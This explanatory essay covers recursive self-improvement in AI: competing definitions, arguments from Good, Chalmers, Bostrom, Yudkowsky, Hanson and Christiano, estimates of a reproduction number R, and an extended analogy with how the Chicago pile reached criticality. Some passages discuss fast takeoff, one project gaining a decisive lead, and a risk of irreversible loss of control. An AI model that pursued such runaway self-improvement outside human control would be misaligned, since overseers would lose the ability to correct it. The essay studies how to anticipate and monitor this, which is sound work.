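# Recursive self-improvement in AI: whether it has a critical threshold, and how approach to one could be monitored

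## What is recursive self-improvement, and what kind of threshold could it have?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help produce more capable AI systems, which then help produce the next. Mathematicians and philosophers discussed it for decades before any machine could take part. Language models now write code, run experiments and check results at the companies that develop them, so earlier models contribute to each new one. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. If every gain in capability leads to a larger one, progress could sustain itself, much as a nuclear chain reaction does, and there might be a definite threshold where this begins.

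### Good's argument

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

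Good's conclusion is stronger than his premises. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small or the work may take a long time. For example, a machine with a capability of 100 could design a successor of 110, which designs one of 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the one before. Every machine would design a better one, but none would ever reach 120. Alternatively, every gain could be a full 10 points, but each design could take twice as long as the last, so that the first takes one year, the second two and the third four. Improvement would never stop, but it would become extremely slow. To get an explosion, Good needed a further premise, that the ability to design grows faster than the difficulty of the next design. He mentioned one obstacle, a science-fiction machine that refused to design a better one, but that concerns the machine's willingness rather than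 the difficulty of the work.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a candidate for the missing premise in 2010. The economist Tom Cunningham quotes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) as the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis specifies the size of each improvement but not how long it takes. It also makes an assumption about returns to research, and evidence from other industries counts against it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. They object to Good's argument because ideas may become harder to find, or a scarce input may hold up the loop.

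Accounts of current events often don't explain why AI progress would keep accelerating. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes a company that hands research to its AI, so that the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work, and brings the one after it sooner still. The first speedup is plausible, but the further speedup needs an argument.

### Once around the loop

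Inside a company such as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the loop starts with ideas. Researchers decide which problem matters and what might help, such as a change in the model's design or a new source of training data. At Anthropic, Claude now usually turns the idea into code. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of its newly merged code. Small experiments come next, to find out cheaply which ideas work. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but lags well behind them in choosing goals.

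Ideas that survive go into a large training run, which sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Staff and automated tests then evaluate the model, and the company uses it in its own research, often before outsiders see it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's recent speed-up comes from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. The generation time is the time from one improvement to its use in producing the next.

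A model can also improve the software around itself, called the scaffold or harness, which consists of the instructions, tools, memory and control code that let the model act in steps as an agent. An agent can read and edit this software. It might, for instance, add a file of notes on failed attempts so that it wastes less effort on the next task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats scaffold improvement as a separate category from AI research. Scaffold changes can accumulate indefinitely, but they get more out of the same model without changing its weights, whereas a laboratory that uses one model to build the next gets a different model.

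In the laboratory's loop, Claude stays as it is and its successor is better, so strictly speaking no *self* improves. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this the "easy" kind and reserves "hard" for an AI that rewrites its own workings while retaining its memories and goals. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) also questions the "self", and he doubts the "improvement" too. He tells readers that recent gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, and that they may not carry over to the other abilities research requires. Chen and his co-authors give that doubt some support, since nearly all the work they survey improves a system against a fixed outside test. Systems that also revise the test, and so their own standard of "better", are rare.

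### Four meanings of one term

Much of the disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement has begun comes from different definitions of the term. In a note for METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, two of its researchers grouped people by how they use it. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Anthropic's essay uses it only for an AI that designs and develops its successor alone. The researcher Nathan Lambert uses it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Usage can also vary within a single outlet. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term for AI that helps speed up AI research; a month later, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) used it for models that build their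 successors without human involvement.

Cunningham and his co-authors avoid the term in their models and define separate conditions instead. A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output today becomes its input tomorrow, which is true of most technologies. *Automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost, though companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that capability growth keeps speeding up with no growth in people, chips or other outside inputs. They reserve *intelligence explosion* for the extreme case in which capability reaches infinity in finite time.

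The last two definitions depend on the shape of growth, which a small example makes plain.

| Kind of growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (10 points a year) | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Exponential (10% a year) | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 |
| Faster than exponential (10%, 20%, 30%, 40%) | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 |

After one year the three are identical. If the growth rate of the fastest keeps rising by 10 percentage points a year, it still stays finite at every date. Other equations reach infinity by a fixed date. For example, if the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No real quantity can behave that way, so the equation must fail by that date.

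The evidence as of late 2026 differs for each of these definitions. Feedback plainly exists. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent rate of improvement at nearly twice the earlier rate and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Full automation has not arrived. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. It is harder to say whether acceleration has become self-sustaining, because that requires measurement.

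### Units of capability and progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Their estimates imply that the index rises about 4.5 points each time the computing used for training doubles.

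METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the usual version, which sets the rate at 50%. A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself runs. The horizon is shorter if the required rate is 80%. Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

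A speed-up on either scale is weak evidence of feedback by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on both, apparently caused by the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The choice of scale also affects whether growth looks exponential. Cunningham's group defines capability as the exponential of the ECI, so a straight line on the index becomes exponential growth in capability.

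Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a training run needed 1,000 chips for a month last year and an equally good model needs 500 for a month this year, efficiency has doubled. One simple measure is the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By that measure, algorithmic progress brought a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026, a doubling roughly every nine months.

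An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5, and if it stays constant, a laboratory must quadruple its staff to double its discoveries. When one quantity affects another through a third, the elasticities of the two steps multiply. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises research output by 0.3%, the feedback from efficiency to research has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

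Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so further progress gets harder, which counteracts this feedback. Suppose the same 1% gain in efficiency makes the next 1% gain 0.8% harder to find. The reproduction number, R, is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder, here 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. With people and chips fixed, efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If the feedback were 1.0 instead, R would be 1.25 and the percentage would grow each year. If R is exactly 1, the two effects balance and efficiency grows exponentially.

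R is different from uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises the output of researchers or the pace of research. Uplift compares work with AI to work without it, while R depends on how much more the next model adds, so a large uplift doesn't by itself imply self-sustaining acceleration. In early 2026, Anthropic staff estimated a fourfold uplift in their own output. Cunningham and his co-authors spread it over the 16 ECI points gained since early 2025 and got about 9% more research productivity per point, below the 15% their model requires for self-sustaining acceleration. They call the calculation very rough and think the 9% is probably rising.

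### Three things called a threshold

Some writers treat the threshold as a level of capability. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine is "good enough" to design a better one, an explosion "will clearly occur". The *AI 2027* forecast of 2025 names a more specific level, the "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Tests can show whether a system has reached such a level, but Good's argument leaves open what happens afterwards.

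Others use "threshold" to mean a degree of automation. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote in 2025 that AI able to stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company would represent "a critical threshold". Ajeya Cotra's *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026) breaks automation into finer stages. At "adequacy", a field could barely keep going without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. These milestones describe who does the work, so a laboratory could pass all of them and still find that the difficulty of further improvements grows faster than its models' ability to make them.

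The critical threshold in the strict sense is the point at which R equals 1. Of the three thresholds, only this one resembles nuclear criticality. A reactor is critical when each fission leads on average to one further fission, even if its power at that moment is tiny. Similarly, R could pass 1 while people still do part of the research, or stay below 1 after full automation. R can also fall back below 1. Cunningham's group give the example of low-level chip software that runs at 50% of its possible efficiency and so can improve only by a factor of two. An AI that excelled only at improving this software would set off a spurt of progress that ended as the software approached that limit.

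Anthropic's policy sets a different kind of threshold, based on the pace of progress. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold applies when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. R may still be below 1, because a laboratory that keeps adding people and chips can run at double its former pace for years without self-sustaining acceleration.

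## Why do some researchers expect a sudden jump and others a gradual rise?

Researchers argued about how suddenly AI would overtake people long before anyone could try to measure R. They call the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems "takeoff". A takeoff can be both continuous and fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares it to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In Davidson's model, AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. People who expect a gradual rise may therefore still be alarmed by its speed. They disagree with those who expect a sudden jump mainly about whether weaker systems will transform the world before stronger ones arrive.

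### One project against the world

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could leave everyone else behind. His side of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A small change in the design of a mind can make a large difference to what it can do. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but only humans do science.
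2. An AI that does AI research works on its own design, so each gain also improves the researcher.
3. The returns on this work don't shrink fast enough to stop the process, which Yudkowsky likened to the start-up of the first nuclear reactor.
4. One project's AI could therefore go from below human level to far above it before its rivals could respond.

Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help to make one another, and UberTool's founders plan to collect a set of these, keep them off the market, and grow in private until the company can take over much of the world economy. Hanson thought investors would be right to doubt this plan, because growth comes mostly from many small improvements that different people make and then sell or copy. A company that relied on its own improvements would miss everyone else's. He expected AI projects to trade with one another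 and speed up together. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* turns this into a condition: self-improvement gives one project a decisive lead only if it is the fastest way for that project to improve.

Yudkowsky replied that better tools leave the toolmaker's brain as it was, whereas an AI would improve the part that does the thinking. This defends his second premise but not his third. He took up the third a few years later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), where the central question is the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a system gets at thinking when it spends its thinking on improving itself. People had cited human evolution, Moore's Law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) and the progress of chess programs as evidence on both sides. He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns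 it believed in, so that this history could refute a wrong curve.

### Chalmers and the size of each step

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more formally. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

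1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every step of Chalmers's argument assumes that no obstacle, such as a war, a ban, or an AI that doesn't want to build a successor, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely obstacle. He also defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so his conclusion is consistent with a rise that lasts a generation.

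The argument for a sudden jump also needs a premise about speed. Chalmers gives an example in which each machine is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor and works twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years, infinitely many generations fit into four years, which produces a finite-time singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. If every new model needed a three-month training run, for example, growth could still be very fast, but it could not reach infinity by any definite date.

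The third step depends on the proportionality thesis, that design ability grows in step with intelligence. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing important. Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that gains stay proportionate over many rounds. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

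Chalmers had partly anticipated the second objection. He wrote that his argument doesn't need general intelligence, only some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and that tends to bring other important abilities with it. He has no comparable answer to the first objection. When he later replied to 26 commentaries on his article, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, the premise he considered most open to attack.

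### Bostrom's crossover point

In *Superintelligence* (2014), as Thorstad presents it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom equates the rate at which a system's intelligence grows with "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

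At first, people supply nearly all the effort that goes into improving an AI system. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on a chapter by Bostrom, quotes his definition of "crossover", the point after which the system's own actions account for most of its further improvement. His argument for a jump is that crossover will come, that the system's effort will then grow with its intelligence, and that recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve) will be low. In one version of his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18.

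Crossover by itself doesn't produce this. Suppose that after crossover the system does all the work, and that its effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. Growth then depends on how recalcitrance changes:

| When intelligence doubles, the effort needed for one more unit | Growth after crossover |
|---|---|
| halves | faster than exponential, with infinity at a definite date |
| stays the same | exponential |
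| doubles | linear |
| quadruples | slower and slower |

The system passes crossover in every row, but R exceeds 1 only in the top row and equals 1 in the second. Bostrom therefore had to show that recalcitrance would fall. He reasoned that if roughly constant human effort had doubled computers' capacity every 18 months, each further unit must have become easier to gain. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant, because semiconductor research expanded enormously over the period.

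*Superintelligence 6* also argues that the case for a fast takeoff is weak. Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because an AI could use up some resources at once, such as spare computers or a library it had not yet read. Each of these resources gives only one boost, and according to the post, they have largely been used up already. The case for a fast takeoff then has to rest on a huge increase in optimization power.

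### Do harder ideas stop the loop?

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis predicts fast growth over many orders of magnitude, that such growth usually slows, and that nobody has given strong evidence for an exception. He cites a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. He also expects ideas to get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

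The software entrepreneur Steve Newman makes a similar case in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He argues that AI can help improve AI without an explosion if the added difficulty of each new advance outweighs the help from the previous one.

Falling research productivity doesn't show that AI meets that condition. Thorstad's main example is semiconductors, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Over that period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Keeping that pace steady took an eighteenfold increase in research effort, or just over four doublings, so effort had to double only once for about every five doublings of transistors. If effort had risen in step with the transistor count, chip progress would have sped up a great deal, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

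Thorstad therefore also has to claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware improves. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing brought at best linear gains in several fields, including chess, Go and weather prediction. But chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had conceded that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The relevant measure for self-improvement is how much research a system can do, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

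Even if physical limits eventually stop self-improvement, it could transform the world first. *Don't Fear the Reaper* challenges Bostrom by arguing that better algorithms can take a system only so far. Commenters on the paper objected that this limit could lie far above human ability.

### Would weaker self-improvers come first?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano based his case for a gradual rise on what happens before the strongest systems exist. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reasoned that:

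1. A slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself.
2. Slightly worse AI would be almost as useful, and many people are trying to build it.
3. So someone will build mediocre self-improvers before anyone builds excellent ones.
4. By the time the excellent ones arrive, the weaker ones will already have transformed the economy.

Christiano proposed a test, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes in its account of his later debate with Yudkowsky. If takeoff is gradual, world output should double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years already requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

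Yudkowsky replied that progress can look smooth on a measure chosen afterwards and still bring abrupt, unexpected changes in the things people care about. For example, a small improvement in an AI's reliability at each step can greatly increase the share of long projects it completes. Suppose that a research project takes 500 steps and that any mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes fewer than 1% of such projects. At 99.9%, it completes about 61%.

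He also returned to human evolution, where a modest change in brains preceded an enormous change in technology. Christiano answers that natural selection was never selecting for technology, so the ability to develop it could appear abruptly as a by-product. AI companies, by contrast, spend heavily on the abilities that make AI useful and have strong reason to find intermediate versions of them.

Events have supported Christiano's third premise more than his conclusion. Weak self-improvers did come first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development by itself in August 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms, up from 1% in March. But the world economy still grows by only a few percent a year. If a company fully automated its AI research in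 the next few years, there would hardly be time for a four-year doubling of the economy beforehand.

Chan and his co-authors suggest that AI research might be among the first kinds of work to be automated, because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. The feedback loop of AI improving AI could then strengthen inside a few laboratories before AI had changed much outside them.

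### What if one ability is missing?

Uneven progress is a problem for both sides. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. A project that takes people ten weeks would still take one week, even if AI did nine weeks' work in an instant. This limit supports a gradual rise only if AI improves at the remaining work by degrees. If a later model takes over all of that work at once, the limit disappears and years of modest speed-ups end in a jump.

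Many researchers think that part is coming up with good research ideas. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two said that AI can produce many ideas and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student suggested this may be because machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical, while most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously.

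One company researcher expected a threshold, a "bootstrapping level" at which a model can judge its own answers well enough that human time no longer limits progress. Another thought the change would be much more gradual and said it was already under way. Chan and his co-authors found no data that would decide between these views, because nobody has measured which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

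### Where researchers stand now

Twenty of Field's 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Because the question was about risk, that figure doesn't measure how many expect a sudden jump. Eighteen participants worried that automated research would amplify other dangers, which could happen gradually. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth.

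Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said academics disagreed because they had not seen the companies' internal progress, and sceptics replied that companies need to impress investors.

The sample can't show how common these views are among AI researchers. Field and his co-authors found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers using terms such as "intelligence explosion", and they asked early participants to suggest others. They also used Claude to categorize the interviews, for example by how serious each participant thought the risk was. The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use and only a fifth expected a public release,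 which weakens Hanson's premise that improvements spread.

Some of the field's best-known academics have since taken the possibility seriously in print. The 22 signatories of the September 2026 paper include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham's group uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for infinite growth.

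Chan and colleagues start with how much labour automation would make available. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and a tenfold margin either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes AI of expert quality that costs no more to run than today's models. It also counts only the number of researchers, many of whom might duplicate one another's work.

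They then ask whether this workforce could make progress faster than research gets harder. Studies of three subfields of AI give central estimates of R between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation. Using average values from those studies, and a first doubling of software quality in 4.5 months, they calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now. For two of the three subfields, however, the 90% range for R extends below 1, where progress would slow. The estimates also come from years in which companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips.

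The paper concludes that an intelligence explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to start one. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, goes further in a November 2026 update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

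Christiano has also become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help reduce it.

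## How does a nuclear pile go critical, and how far does the comparison hold?

The term "critical threshold" comes from nuclear physics, and Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the start-up of the first nuclear reactor. Its builders knew roughly where the threshold lay before they reached it, and they crossed it slowly enough to control the reaction by hand. Whether AI researchers could do either depends on which parts of the physics also apply to AI.

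### The multiplication factor

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the fission releases energy and usually two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei. The rest escape through the surface or are absorbed without causing fission. The University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines the multiplication factor, k, as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is below 1, the pile is subcritical and the chain reaction dies away. At exactly 1 it is critical and the reaction holds steady, and above 1 it is supercritical and the reaction grows.

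Small differences in k compound over many generations. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, with none added from outside:

| k | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366 | none |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 2,705 | about 21 million |

Adding fuel raises k because a larger pile has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. For a given design and purity of materials, k therefore reaches 1 at a particular size.

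The speed of growth also depends on the generation time, which is the time from one set of fissions to the next. *Generation Time*, a page from a training handbook for reactor operators, uses a typical figure of 0.00005 seconds for neutrons that come straight out of a fission, or 20,000 generations a second. If these were the only neutrons, a k of just 1.0006 would multiply them more than 160,000-fold every second, and no operator could react in time.

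### Why a reactor can be controlled

About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission are delayed neutrons, which come from the radioactive decay of certain fission fragments, on average about 12.5 seconds after the fission. The rest are called prompt neutrons. The delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to 0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5, or about 0.08 seconds, which is some 1,600 times longer than the 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons alone.

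The average doesn't quite explain the control, which depends on the reaction needing delayed neutrons to sustain itself. Suppose k is 1.003, so 1,000 neutrons produce 1,003 in the next generation. Between six and seven of those are delayed, leaving about 996 prompt ones. That is too few to replace the previous generation, so the reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive. At a k of about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons alone are enough. The reactor is then "prompt critical", and the delay no longer limits its growth.

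According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Fundamentals Handbook* (1993), neither the neutrons' behavior nor the growth rate changes abruptly as k passes that point. But the growth rate increases enormously over a small range of k. The first reactor, with a k of 1.0006, doubled its power about once a minute. In one of the handbook's worked examples, a k of 1.0025 gives a doubling time of 12 to 13 seconds. At 1.01, well past prompt critical, power would double about every hundredth of a second. In normal operation, operators never let k come near the prompt critical value. The margin between critical and prompt critical is even smaller for plutonium-239, since only about 0.2% of its neutrons are delayed.

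### Seeing the threshold from below

A subcritical pile isn't silent. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and operators often add a stronger source. Each source neutron starts a short chain of fissions, which dies out but adds neutrons along the way. If the source supplies S neutrons per generation, the total settles at

S × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S / (1 − k).

For a source of 100 neutrons per generation, this gives:

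| k | Steady level | Source ÷ level (1 − k) | Generations to come within 1% of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 459 |

The steady level is hard to use as a warning because it grows without limit as the pile nears the critical point, so no particular value marks that point. Its inverse falls to zero there. Operators therefore add fuel or withdraw a control rod in steps, wait for the count to settle after each one, and plot its inverse. They then extend the line to zero to find where the pile will become critical. The last column of the table shows why they have to wait longer as they get closer.

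The handbook gives an example in which an operator withdraws a control rod and the count rate rises only from 50 a second to 120 by the time the rod is 8 inches out. A line through the inverse counts at 6 and 8 inches reaches zero at about 13 inches, where the reactor does become critical. Early estimates can be far too high, because the first two inches of withdrawal have little effect. A line through the first two readings would put the critical point at 22 inches, so operators have to keep measuring as they approach.

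### Chicago, 1942

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first reactor in a squash court under the stands of a Chicago stadium. They called it a pile because they built it by stacking layers of graphite bricks, many of which held lumps of uranium or uranium oxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium-235. The group had already built 30 smaller piles, none of which could become critical, to test materials and measure how well different arrangements multiplied neutrons.

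As the big pile grew, they left a piece of indium foil near its centre every night and measured the next morning how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The plain inverse of this count would have been misleading, because in a growing pile the count at the centre rises with the square of the radius even if the materials only just replace their neutrons. In Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, the figure to watch is therefore the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the count:

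| Layers built | Count per minute | Radius squared ÷ count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The last column approaches zero near layer 56. A straight line through the readings at layers 25 and 36 would have put the critical point near layer 50, so in this case the early estimate was too low, which is the safer error. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, the pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height the most cautious estimates called for. The builders added one more layer and stopped. Meanwhile, strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the pile subcritical, and any one strip was enough.

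The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes the test on 2 December. The physicist George Weil pulled out the last control rod in steps. At 10:37 he drew it to the 13-foot mark, the counters sped up, and the trace on the chart leveled off where Fermi had said it would. The same thing happened after each further step until, shortly before lunch, an automatic safety rod dropped in because someone had set its limit too low. In the afternoon Weil pulled the control rod out another foot, and this time the trace kept climbing. Fermi timed the rise repeatedly to check that the rate stayed constant. The safety rods ended the run after 28 minutes, when the pile was producing about half a watt.

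Just after a control rod moved, the intensity rose both in a pile slightly below critical and in one slightly above it. Observers could tell the two apart only by waiting to see whether the intensity levelled off, which took a long time near the threshold. With a control rod one centimetre from its critical position, Fermi measured a response time of about four hours.

According to the Nuclear Museum, when someone asked Fermi what he would do if anything went wrong, he replied, "I will walk away – leisurely". Delayed neutrons make that answer less reckless than it sounds, because even with every cadmium strip out, the pile was less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

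### Two different jumps

The development of nuclear weapons was much more abrupt than that of the pile, and the two are easy to confuse. Grace (2015) distinguishes them in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, an article for the research group AI Impacts. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 about 5 million times. The jump happened because nuclear reactions release far more energy than the chemical reactions they replaced, and nothing in between was available. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

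The other jump happens inside a single pile, which goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as its builders add material. Researchers who compare AI with criticality mean this jump, but it explains very little of the jump in weapons. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion, so even if the power of bombs had climbed gradually between the two, those few years would have matched about a thousand years of earlier progress. The sudden arrival of nuclear weapons and AI's supposed resemblance to them are therefore not, by themselves, a reason to expect AI to arrive suddenly.

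Grace writes that little happens in a pile until it reaches critical mass, which is right in absolute terms. By Fermi's conversion from counts to power, the Chicago pile was producing about three thousandths of a watt at layer 54, too little for a visitor standing next to it to notice. But the count had risen nearly 300-fold since layer 15, and the people measuring the pile could predict the layer at which it would go critical.

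In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky used the Chicago pile to argue that a continuous process can have very different results on either side of a threshold. He compared a k of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006. At the lower value, the pile multiplies a steady source of neutrons about 1,700 times and then levels off. At the higher value, the reaction doubles about every minute by Fermi's figure (every two minutes in the essay), growing roughly a thousandfold every ten minutes until something stops it. Yudkowsky is right that a difference of about a tenth of one percent decides the outcome. The example gives less support to the idea of a sudden jump, because the two piles would have been hard to tell apart for the first minute or so.

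### What plays the part of the neutrons?

A comparison with AI research has to match up the parts. One reasonable way to do it is this:

| In the pile | In AI research |
|---|---|
| A neutron | One improvement, say a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency |
| A neutron generation | One pass around the feedback loop |
| k | The number of further improvements each one leads to; its counterpart is R |
| The outside source | Improvements that people make without help from AI |
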